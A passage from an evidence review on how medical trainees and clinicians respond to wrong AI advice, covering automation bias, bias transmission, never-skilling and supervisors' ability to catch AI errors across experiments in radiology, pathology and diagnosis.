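Some discussions of AI in medical education include the claim that over a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers. It most likely comes from Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*. In January 2024, during a revision lecture at Imperial College London, they showed final-year students GPT-3.5's answers to ten exam questions. Five of the answers were wrong, and the students had to say whether each of the ten was correct. 148 students agreed to let the researchers use their responses.

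On the five questions that GPT-3.5 answered wrongly, an average of about 29% of students missed the error. The share ranged from 17% to 41% and exceeded a third on only two of the five. Across all ten questions, including the five that GPT-3.5 answered correctly, the median share of students who judged the answer correctly was 61%.

Later work has changed the meaning of a second figure from the same study. When Waldock and colleagues left out students who had made the right judgment for a vague or inaccurate reason, the median fell to 56%. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites this as students' accuracy in identifying AI errors "even with such training", meaning training in how to evaluate LLM answers. Waldock and colleagues gave no such training. They asked students which parts of their ordinary medical education had helped. The 56% again covers students' judgments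 of both right and wrong LLM answers.

Even the corrected figure of 29% is weak evidence about ordinary work. The students knew their task was to judge the AI, whereas a resident on a ward gets no such prompt. The response rate also fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another, and the students who kept answering may not have been typical.

### Trainees also reject correct answers

Waldock and colleagues' students were more likely to reject a correct answer from GPT-3.5 than to accept an incorrect one. Between 36% and 53% of them said that a correct answer was wrong, with an average of about 43%. Asking people to look for errors may well make them see too many, but the result is evidence against the view that trainees simply believe whatever an LLM tells them.

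Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the rejection of good automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, had preferred their own wrong judgment.

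Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can detect both when people abandon a correct identification and when they stick to a wrong one. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

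The cadets are trainees too, and West Point teaches all of them about AI and decision-making. Kahn and colleagues think this teaching likely helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets chose a military academy rather than being randomly assigned to one, so they may differ from the public in other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

A trial in rheumatology also suggests that trainees can use AI selectively. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who worked with an LLM made more accurate diagnoses than both students without one and the LLM alone. They couldn't have beaten the LLM by copying it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes or got better answers from it through their questions.

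Trainees need to be able to tell good AI advice from bad. A resident who distrusts every AI output will reject the wrong ones, but she will also ignore a correct warning about a drug interaction.

### Why trainees accept wrong answers

Researchers usually give four reasons why trainees accept wrong AI output: they know too little to check it, the explanations sound convincing, they lack confidence, and checking takes effort. The evidence is strongest for lack of knowledge.

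Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced primary care doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, explains that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, but for someone with less experience "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A mammography experiment covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* found the same pattern among radiologists, although the most experienced readers were still clearly susceptible. Neither experiment could randomly assign experience, so other differences between juniors and seniors may contribute.

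Khanna and colleagues' results complicate this account. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy most among capable students who were unsure of themselves, by 12.4 points. Weak students who were sure of themselves lost much less, and they gained 9.9 points when the AI was right. Part of the reason may be that a student who has put most of her points on the right drug has more accuracy to lose than one who was wrong from the start. Still, a resident can know enough to catch an AI's error and accept it anyway because she doesn't trust her own knowledge.

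Nguyen's editorial argues that students and residents are prone to automation bias partly because they doubt their own skills, but it offers no measurements. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by how far a student concentrated her points, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. In the earlier version of their paper, students who had spread their points widely before seeing the AI's advice lost 14.4 points when the AI explained its advice and was wrong, and gained 13.8 when it was right. Some of this is sensible, because someone who doesn't know the answer should be more open to advice. But explanations also raised confidence from 0.840 to 0.886 even when the AI was wrong.

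It's less clear that fluent language is to blame. Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that an LLM's explanations are equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong. However, their experiment compared advice with and without an explanation, and an explanation adds medical content as well as good prose. To isolate fluency, researchers would need to vary how polished the explanation sounded while keeping its content the same. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* offers suggestive evidence from the skin experiment, where people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. But explanations don't always mislead. In one experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, they made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

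The argument that trainees accept wrong outputs to avoid the effort of checking rests mostly on research outside training. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment fit this description, since they missed dangerous prescriptions despite having a drug reference available. The scoping review links over-reliance to time pressure in a few studies. But the trainee experiments in this section did not vary how long it took to check an answer, so they can't show how much a busy shift increases over-reliance.

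Not knowing that AI makes mistakes is probably a minor reason trainees accept wrong outputs. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is a randomised trial of whether such a warning changes how medical students take ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. The warning failed, as the title states, and a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

When people see the AI's suggestion seems to matter more. In the skin experiment, people, even doctors, deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Khanna, Hayden, Cîrlig and their colleagues all asked trainees for their own answer first. A resident who types a patient's symptoms into an LLM before thinking about the diagnosis has no earlier answer to defend, so their experiments may understate how readily she would accept an error.

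Supervision might also affect how readily trainees accept wrong AI output. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares Teng and colleagues' trial with a study of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools for 12 months on clinical rotations, under experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may help explain why the two studies' findings differ, though they doubt it is enough by itself. However, the students in the longer study rated their own abilities. In Teng and colleagues' trial, students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a trainee's belief that she thinks critically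 about AI is weak evidence that she would catch its mistakes.

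## What does a trainee retain once the AI is removed?

A trainee who accepts a wrong AI output may forget it within a day or keep using it as something she knows. In the swollen-legs example, which of these happens determines whether the resident reaches the last of the four steps, repeating her mistake on a night shift two months later. Acceptance experiments such as the trial by Teng and colleagues don't show which happens, because they measure answers while the student can still see the AI's explanation.

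To learn what trainees retain, researchers have to remove the AI and measure unaided performance. They also need a comparison group that never had the AI, since people make mistakes of their own and improve with practice. To find out whether an effect lasts, they also have to wait before testing, and few studies do all three.

### Learning a wrong rule from labels

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of bias transmission in trainees, an experiment with 86 first- and third-year medical students. The researchers made up a disease, Lindsay syndrome, so that no student could know about it beforehand. The "tissue samples" were grids of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, and students diagnosed each patient by judging which colour was more common. A mostly dark sample meant that the patient had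 the disease for some students' cases and was healthy for others'.

After a short practice round, the researchers randomly assigned 43 students to work with a simulated AI and 43 to work alone. Each group classified 60 samples. Students in the AI group saw a label on every sample, "positive" or "negative", before they answered. The AI labelled 50 samples correctly and mislabelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The researchers kept these 40/60 samples out of the first ten so that early mistakes wouldn't put students off the AI. They didn't tell students how accurate the AI was or whether their answers were right.

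Both groups then classified 25 new samples without AI. Five were 40/60 samples, and another five had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40/60 samples while the AI was on | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40/60 samples after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on the other samples while the AI was on | 0% | 1% |
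| Errors on the other samples after the AI was gone (ambiguous ones excluded) | 0% | 2% |
| Ambiguous samples given the label that the AI had wrongly put on 40/60 samples | 76% | 39% |

The first row shows automation bias and the second shows bias transmission. On 40/60 samples, the AI group's error rate was 34 percentage points higher than the controls' while the AI was present and 25 points higher after it was removed, so roughly three quarters of the effect persisted. These are group averages, so they don't show whether about a quarter of the students had fully adopted the AI's error or whether most of them wavered.

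The controls rarely misread a 40/60 sample, so the students who followed the AI had good evidence on the screen that it was wrong. They could have caught the error by applying the rule from their instructions.

The AI gave no reasons for its labels. Vicente and colleagues conclude that students picked up its rule simply by seeing the same kind of sample with the same label again and again. The full set of labels helps to explain how. A student for whom mostly dark cells meant disease saw this pattern:

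| Share of dark cells | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | negative | negative | negative | none | positive | positive | positive |
| AI's label | negative | negative | positive | (never shown with AI) | positive | positive | positive |

The AI's labels break the rule that students had learned, but they perfectly fit a slightly different rule, in which a sample is positive once about 40% of its cells are dark. To a student, the AI may therefore have looked like a consistent system with a different threshold rather than a good system with occasional lapses. With nobody to tell her who was right, she could easily shift her own threshold to match.

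A shift in the students' threshold would also explain why they made the same error on ambiguous samples, which they had never seen with an AI label. A 50/50 sample lies between a 40/60 sample and a 60/40 one, and the AI had called both of those positive. A student who had adopted the AI's threshold would call the 50/50 sample positive too, and would probably feel that she was just applying what she knew.

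The results on the ambiguous samples may have a simpler explanation, though. Because of its errors, the AI gave one label to 40 samples and the other to 20, when the true split was 30 each. A student who had noticed only that one label was more common might have guessed that label whenever she couldn't tell. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. But guessing is much less likely to explain the errors on 40/60 samples, since the controls found those easy.

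The radiology resident whose software mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs could pick up a shifted threshold in the same way. She might start to read faint lines on X-rays as signs of a collapsed lung, including kinds of line the software never marked. A supervisor who knew the software's fault and checked only for skin folds would then miss part of the problem.

The same process can also pass on good judgment. Vicente and colleagues argue that people readily copy those they regard as experts and may do the same with a capable machine. They cite research on records of the board game Go, which found that human players made more accurate and more original decisions after AlphaGo, a very strong Go program, appeared.

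Their own experiment produced a small gain of this kind. On samples the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors after it was removed, compared with 2% among the controls. Because the controls made so few errors, a large benefit was impossible. The gain is also less certain than the harm. The statistical test appears to have treated each student's many answers as independent, which makes a small difference look more reliable than it is. The difference on 40/60 samples is large enough to remain reliable despite this problem.

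Students didn't seem to notice that the AI had misled them. After the AI was removed, those who made more errors on 40/60 samples tended to rate it as more helpful and more accurate (correlations of 0.63 and 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match). The AI group as a whole trusted medical AI no less than the controls did. Supervisors may therefore learn little by asking trainees whether a tool has ever misled them, even if the trainees answer sincerely.

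### How far the experiment reaches

Vicente and colleagues used a task much simpler than diagnosis, with one visual feature and one rule that anyone could learn in a few minutes. They argue that students who absorb an AI's errors on such an easy task may absorb them even more readily on a hard one, where errors are more difficult to spot. That is plausible, but real cases also give a trainee more reasons to doubt the AI, such as a textbook or test result that contradicts it, or a patient who fails to improve.

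The second phase followed immediately after the first, so the experiment shows only that the error persisted for minutes after the AI was removed. Nobody knows whether it would have lasted until the next day, let alone two months. Vicente and colleagues recommend a longer gap between the phases in future studies.

The students also worked without feedback or a supervisor, so the experiment leaves out the third step. A resident whose attending corrects her work silently is in much the same position as these students. The experiment doesn't show how much of the AI's influence would remain if the attending explained the correction.

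An earlier study gives some reason to think the effect is repeatable. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, report three experiments in which members of the public did a similar classification task with or without a biased AI. Those who had used the AI kept making its errors after it was removed. Vicente and colleagues had thought medical students might be more careful, since the task resembled their future work, but the students were susceptible too. However, the two studies share authors and a type of task, so they are better evidence that the result repeats than that it applies widely.

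In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report experiments outside medicine with 1,401 participants. People who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and the effect was larger than when people interacted with other people. One of the AI systems was a widely used image generator, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on software invented for an experiment. Glickman and Sharot note that AI judgments tend to be less noisy than human ones, which may partly explain why the AI systems had a larger effect. An AI tool that repeats the same mistake gives a trainee a consistent pattern to absorb, which she wouldn't get from five attendings with conflicting opinions.

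There is much less evidence from real clinical work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about a kidney blockage in children. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had guessed which criteria the model used and adopted them. This is the closest parallel to a resident who starts making decisions the way a tool at work does, but a single case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

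The same paper also found that a warning about AI error reduces the bias people acquire, whereas the warning in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues failed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the first concerns what people learn from an AI and the second concerns whether they accept its answer at the time.

### Skills that never form

Never-skilling, unlike bias transmission, doesn't depend on errors in the AI's output. The news article *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) summarises a proposal by Nan Liu and his team at the Duke-NUS Medical School that never-skilling happens in three ways. A student may never develop clinical reasoning because the AI provides the answers. She may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. And she may lose the habit of monitoring her own reasoning, so she no longer notices when she is unsure.

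These are proposed mechanisms, and few data exist on any of them in medical trainees. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez caution against treating surveys of how often students use AI, or how much they like it, as direct evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. A student who asks an LLM ten questions a day may be using it to avoid work or to do extra work.

In the best-known experiment on the problem, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classes in the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades, and the experiment's four 90-minute mathematics sessions covered around 15% of the semester's curriculum.

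The researchers compared three ways of doing practice problems. The control group used textbooks and class notes. A second group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots, GPT Base and GPT Tutor, that were meant to help students practise. Students did better while they had either chatbot, but without AI, the GPT Base group got grades 17% lower than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The harm was largely absent in the GPT Tutor group.

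Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students who copy a worked solution don't practise solving the problem, as they would if they had only a hint and had to do the next step themselves. According to PsyPost, the researchers had instructed GPT Base to act as a mathematics tutor. That instruction evidently wasn't enough to stop students from relying on it this way, which matters for any training programme that plans to give students a general chatbot and tell it to teach.

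Because this was a randomised trial with a control group and a test without AI, it can show that access to GPT Base caused the lower grades. It provides less evidence about why GPT Tutor was safer, because the two versions differed in both the teachers' input and the use of hints, and either could have made the difference. GPT Tutor also avoided the harm without making students more skilled. They did better in practice but ended up about where a textbook would have left them.

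The result doesn't apply directly to professional training. Residents have more reason to care about a skill they expect to use on patients than schoolchildren have to care about algebra. But residents are also busier, and a finished answer is probably more tempting when six patients are waiting.

Newer studies suggest that adults are affected too. Trattner (2026) reviews several of them in *Verification Learning Theory*, a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed. In a preregistered experiment by Wiles and colleagues, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but when they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. This is milder than the school result because the consultants had apparently not lost any knowledge. Shen and Tamkin report in a preprint that using AI impaired learning in programming.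 Rani and colleagues followed people who discussed doubtful claims with an AI for four weeks. The AI improved their judgments while they were using it, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell over that period. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the AI caused the decline.

How an AI gives help seems to matter for adults too. Trattner cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. But when they made a choice and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. This is a reason to doubt that answering first, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, is enough for learning, since a trainee can commit to an answer, see the AI's answer and skip the explanation.

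### A model of checking

Trattner has also proposed a mathematical model, Verification Learning Theory, of why accurate assistance might teach so little. It covers people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant that offers a verdict. After each claim, they get a correct explanation from another source. In the model, people learn mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and they check less when they believe the assistant is reliable.

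The first part of the model describes how that belief changes. Someone told that the assistant has reliability *ρ* treats the statement as though it were worth *κ* observed verdicts. After she has seen *n* verdicts, of which *m* were right, her estimate of its reliability is:

(*κρ* + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Suppose a trainee hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this statement the same weight as ten verdicts she has seen herself. If she then sees 24 correct verdicts in a row, her estimate rises to (8 + 24) / 34, or about 94%. Because she has seen no errors, she now expects them about 6% of the time instead of 20%, and the warning has lost most of its effect.

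In the second part, her estimate affects whether she checks. She is less likely to check when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when she is more confident in her own ability. This applies only when she can complete the task by copying the verdict, which some tasks make impossible. In Trattner's example, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The assistant correctly says the evidence is insufficient. A learner who has to say which change to the trial would alter that verdict can't copy the answer, and must notice that the trial studied the wrong people.

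In the model's account of memory, each check strengthens the rule that the learner applied. This strength fades over time, but more slowly if she spaces out her checks. Reading the explanation without having checked strengthens the rule much less. The model therefore predicts that an assistant that is always right can teach learners less than one that sometimes errs, as long as they get a correct explanation afterwards.

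Trattner simulated a test of unaided judgment 90 days after practice. The simulated learners checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, and 57% when it sometimes made mistakes. They scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the test after practicing with the fallible assistant. With an assistant that was always right, they scored 5.8 points higher when the task forced them to check every claim than when they could copy its verdict.

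This simulation had no human participants, and Trattner is clear that it doesn't validate the theory. Simulated learners who check more do better because he assumed that learning comes from checking. The model is useful because experiments could prove it wrong. If a task forces everyone to check, people's beliefs about the assistant should make no difference to what they learn. A clear difference would count against the strict version of the theory.

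The model assumes that an explanation teaches little unless the learner has first checked the evidence. Trattner concedes that this is least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples. A first-year medical student might learn more from reading a good solution than from struggling with a problem she doesn't know how to solve. The model also assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim. The resident with the swollen-legs patient and the students in Vicente and colleagues' experiment got no explanation, so the model can't account for how they learned something false.

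### Evidence that trainees benefit

Some experiments, though not all, have found that trainees learn from accurate AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes two that used AI to train medical students to read X-rays. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, students who trained with AI became significantly better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In Dao and colleagues' experiment, students who had used AI read chest X-rays no better than a control group.

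The review offers two reasons for the difference. The hip software answered a single yes-or-no question, while the chest software looked for several findings and was less accurate. The students also practised on 100 hip images but only 15 chest images. Both reasons fit the idea that people learn from repeated pairings of case and label, because the hip training provided more pairings and more reliable labels.

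Other studies measure performance only while the AI is on. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists of Varying Experience Levels*, a Singapore study, senior residents' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) rose from 55.4% to 64.1% with AI. Consultants' sensitivity rose only from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents appear to benefit more than consultants while using AI, but the study did not test whether they keep any of that gain once it is removed.

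Readers can easily overlook this distinction when they compare studies. Cottingham contrasts research on experienced endoscopists, who seemed to lose some skill after a period with AI, with a report that radiology residents who used it made fewer errors. She quotes Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, as saying the two are "not really comparable" because the populations, designs and specialties differ. The report on residents most closely resembles *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues. If that is the study Cottingham means, the two also differ in that the endoscopists' performance was measured without AI and the residents' improvement was measured with it.

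Savardi and colleagues asked eight residents at an Italian hospital to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays. The researchers compared each resident's scores with a consensus of five experienced radiologists. Residents read 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with its scores always on display. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases.

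The residents' errors were significantly smaller in both AI conditions than without AI. They also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.665 without AI, 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always on, where 1 is perfect agreement. Easier images don't explain the improvement, since the five radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets used with AI. If the residents read the sets in the order listed here, practice might explain some of it.

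Savardi and colleagues agreed beforehand that an error of up to two points was acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly larger than that, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with it. They stopped growing once the AI's error exceeded three points, and the paper describes the residents as resilient. But on those images the residents were still off by an average of 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with it always on, both outside the acceptable range. They may have found the same images hard without AI, but the study can't establish this because they saw each image under only one condition.

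Moderate AI errors may be more worrying for training than large ones. A resident who notices that the AI has badly misjudged a lung will probably not learn to repeat the error, but one who follows the AI when it is three points off has no sense that anything is wrong. The students in Vicente and colleagues' study were similarly unaware of a problem when they adopted an AI's rule.

Savardi and colleagues call the improvement upskilling, but their results don't show that any resident became more skilled. To test that, they would have needed to have the residents read another set of images without AI afterwards, and compare their performance with that of residents who had practised without it. With eight residents, even this comparison would have given only a rough estimate.

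### Supervised students who used AI for a year

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking among medical students under supervision* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that AI helps trainees to think. Ong and colleagues contrasted this study with Teng's trial. The students were in their fourth or fifth year at three Chinese medical universities and worked full-time in teaching hospitals. They used software that reads scans and software that suggests diagnoses from patient records. The researchers surveyed them at the start, after six months and after a year, and 372 of the original 450 completed all three surveys.

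The surveys measured how actively students used the AI, how well they thought they understood it (their AI literacy) and how critically they thought about medical problems, each on a seven-point scale. All three scores rose over the year, with the mean for AI use going from 3.12 to 5.41 and the mean for critical thinking from 4.23 to 4.78. The rise in critical thinking can't be attributed to AI, because there was no group without it and a year on the wards would probably have raised the score anyway.

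Yang and colleagues therefore relied on differences between students. They found that a student's AI use at one survey predicted her critical-thinking score at the next, after allowing for her earlier score. Students whose initial AI use was one standard deviation above average had critical-thinking scores about 0.23 standard deviations higher six months later, or roughly 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. The link through AI literacy was stronger among students who said they wanted to master the material than among those more concerned with appearing competent.

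This pattern is evidence against the simplest version of the never-skilling argument, in which more AI use always means less thinking. But it doesn't show that AI use caused the improvement. More conscientious students might have used the AI more and also developed faster, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured differences could explain the result.

A bigger problem is that the two self-rating scales overlap. The scale for AI use included a question about how critically students evaluated the AI's recommendations before applying them, and the scale for critical thinking covered whether they evaluated evidence systematically before reaching a diagnosis. A student who sees herself as a careful thinker would score high on both, whatever she actually does. Nobody tested whether the students could diagnose patients, with or without the AI.

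One of the study's main figures is also inconsistent with its other numbers. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of the association between early AI use and later critical thinking to better AI literacy. But they report this indirect link as 0.142 out of a total of 0.237, which is 60%. Multiplying the link's two steps (0.341 and 0.289) gives 0.099, or about 42% of the total. The mistake doesn't change the direction of the finding, but it is a reason not to quote the 38%.

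Yang and colleagues believe supervision was essential, because a student who disagrees with an AI often can't tell which of them is wrong, and an experienced clinician can. The argument is sensible, and the resident with the swollen-legs patient needed that kind of help. But all 372 students had supervisors, and the researchers didn't measure how good the supervision was or how often anyone corrected an AI error. To test the argument, they would have had to vary the supervision and then see what the students could do without the AI.

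## How well do experienced clinicians catch wrong AI outputs?

In the third of the four steps, a trainee's error gets past the supervisor. Whether this happens depends partly on whether the supervisor would recognise the wrong output if she saw it. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which qualified doctors worked on cases with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Doctors like these supervise residents, but none of the experiments had them supervise a trainee. They also had an advantage over the attending who heard the swollen-legs case, because they saw the AI's output themselves and believed that software had produced it. He could, however, have questioned the resident or gone to look at the legs.

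### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually from a simulation of one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

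| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years of experience, got only 45.5% of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. This is a rough figure because there were only five of them. It comes from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

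When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups scored about 80%. This should also worry supervisors, because an attending who saw a resident work only on such cases would have little chance of noticing how much less the resident knew than a senior colleague. The groups differed when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow it when it suggested a higher category than the true one, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

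The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that wrong suggestions do. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The table compares how well they did with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, so some of the gap is the benefit of the correct ones. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

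Doctors may be misled just as easily by people as by AI. The same review describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. This matters for supervision because an attending often hears the AI's error from a resident, without knowing that an AI was involved. But the human advice in the experiment was attributed to an expert, and an attending presumably gives less weight to a resident's opinion.

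### Physicians who had studied AI's mistakes

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. These physicians should have been unusually alert to errors because they had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see unaltered recommendations and the other half to see recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

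Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the seeded errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the seeded errors.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

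The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice, even when asking for it was optional. It can't show that the training was useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done much worse. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may have come from the help that correct recommendations gave the first group, as in the mammogram experiment.

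### Cancers that the software did not mark

Supervisors can also make omission errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers in England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen 14 cases in which the system missed a cancer. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

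The readers dealt better with false marks. On 14 healthy cases in which the system marked something, median specificity (the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report, describes one normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious in it without the AI, but only two did with it. The system scored the marks 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

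Both changes could also have happened because the readers became less willing to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The round without AI always came first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from a change that would have happened anyway. A drop of 32 points would be very large for such a change, though.

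Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. That is about one fewer pause in a 30-second reading, which seems too small a difference to explain so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. If so, telling supervisors to look at the whole image wouldn't be enough, because they also have to trust what they see.

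An earlier eye-tracking study was more encouraging. RSNA (2025) announced that AI had made radiologists more accurate on screening mammograms and helped them focus on suspicious areas. Hall (2025) reports that the study covered 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and found a 4% improvement in a combined measure of accuracy but no difference in sensitivity or specificity alone. These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, because average accuracy across a set of mammograms can improve even if radiologists do worse on the few cancers that the AI misses.

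### How often doctors give up a right answer

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to count how often someone has the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI. The rate of such reversals was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range the researchers cite from Goddard and colleagues' review of other medical fields.

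Reversals don't capture all of the AI's influence, because people often move only part of the way towards advice. A common measure of this uses a person's initial estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Averaging the two estimates is reasonable when the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but an AI that consistently overestimates will also raise its users' estimates, often by too little for anyone to notice. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their first estimates relied on the AI less.

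Such rates depend heavily on which answers researchers include in the total, so 7% may be less mild than it sounds next to the mammogram results. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, published enough detail to show how much this choice matters. In Sweden, they asked 259 general practitioners, doctors training in general practice and medical students to classify 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs with advice from an invented AI, which was right about 18 and wrong about three.

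Participants were initially right about the three wrongly labelled photographs 322 times, and they abandoned the right answer 174 times (54%) after seeing the AI's wrong advice. Those 174 changes make up 22% of the 777 answers about these photographs and 3% of all 5,439 answers. The 54% is the most useful figure for judging supervisors because it measures how often doctors who know the answer give it up when the AI disagrees.

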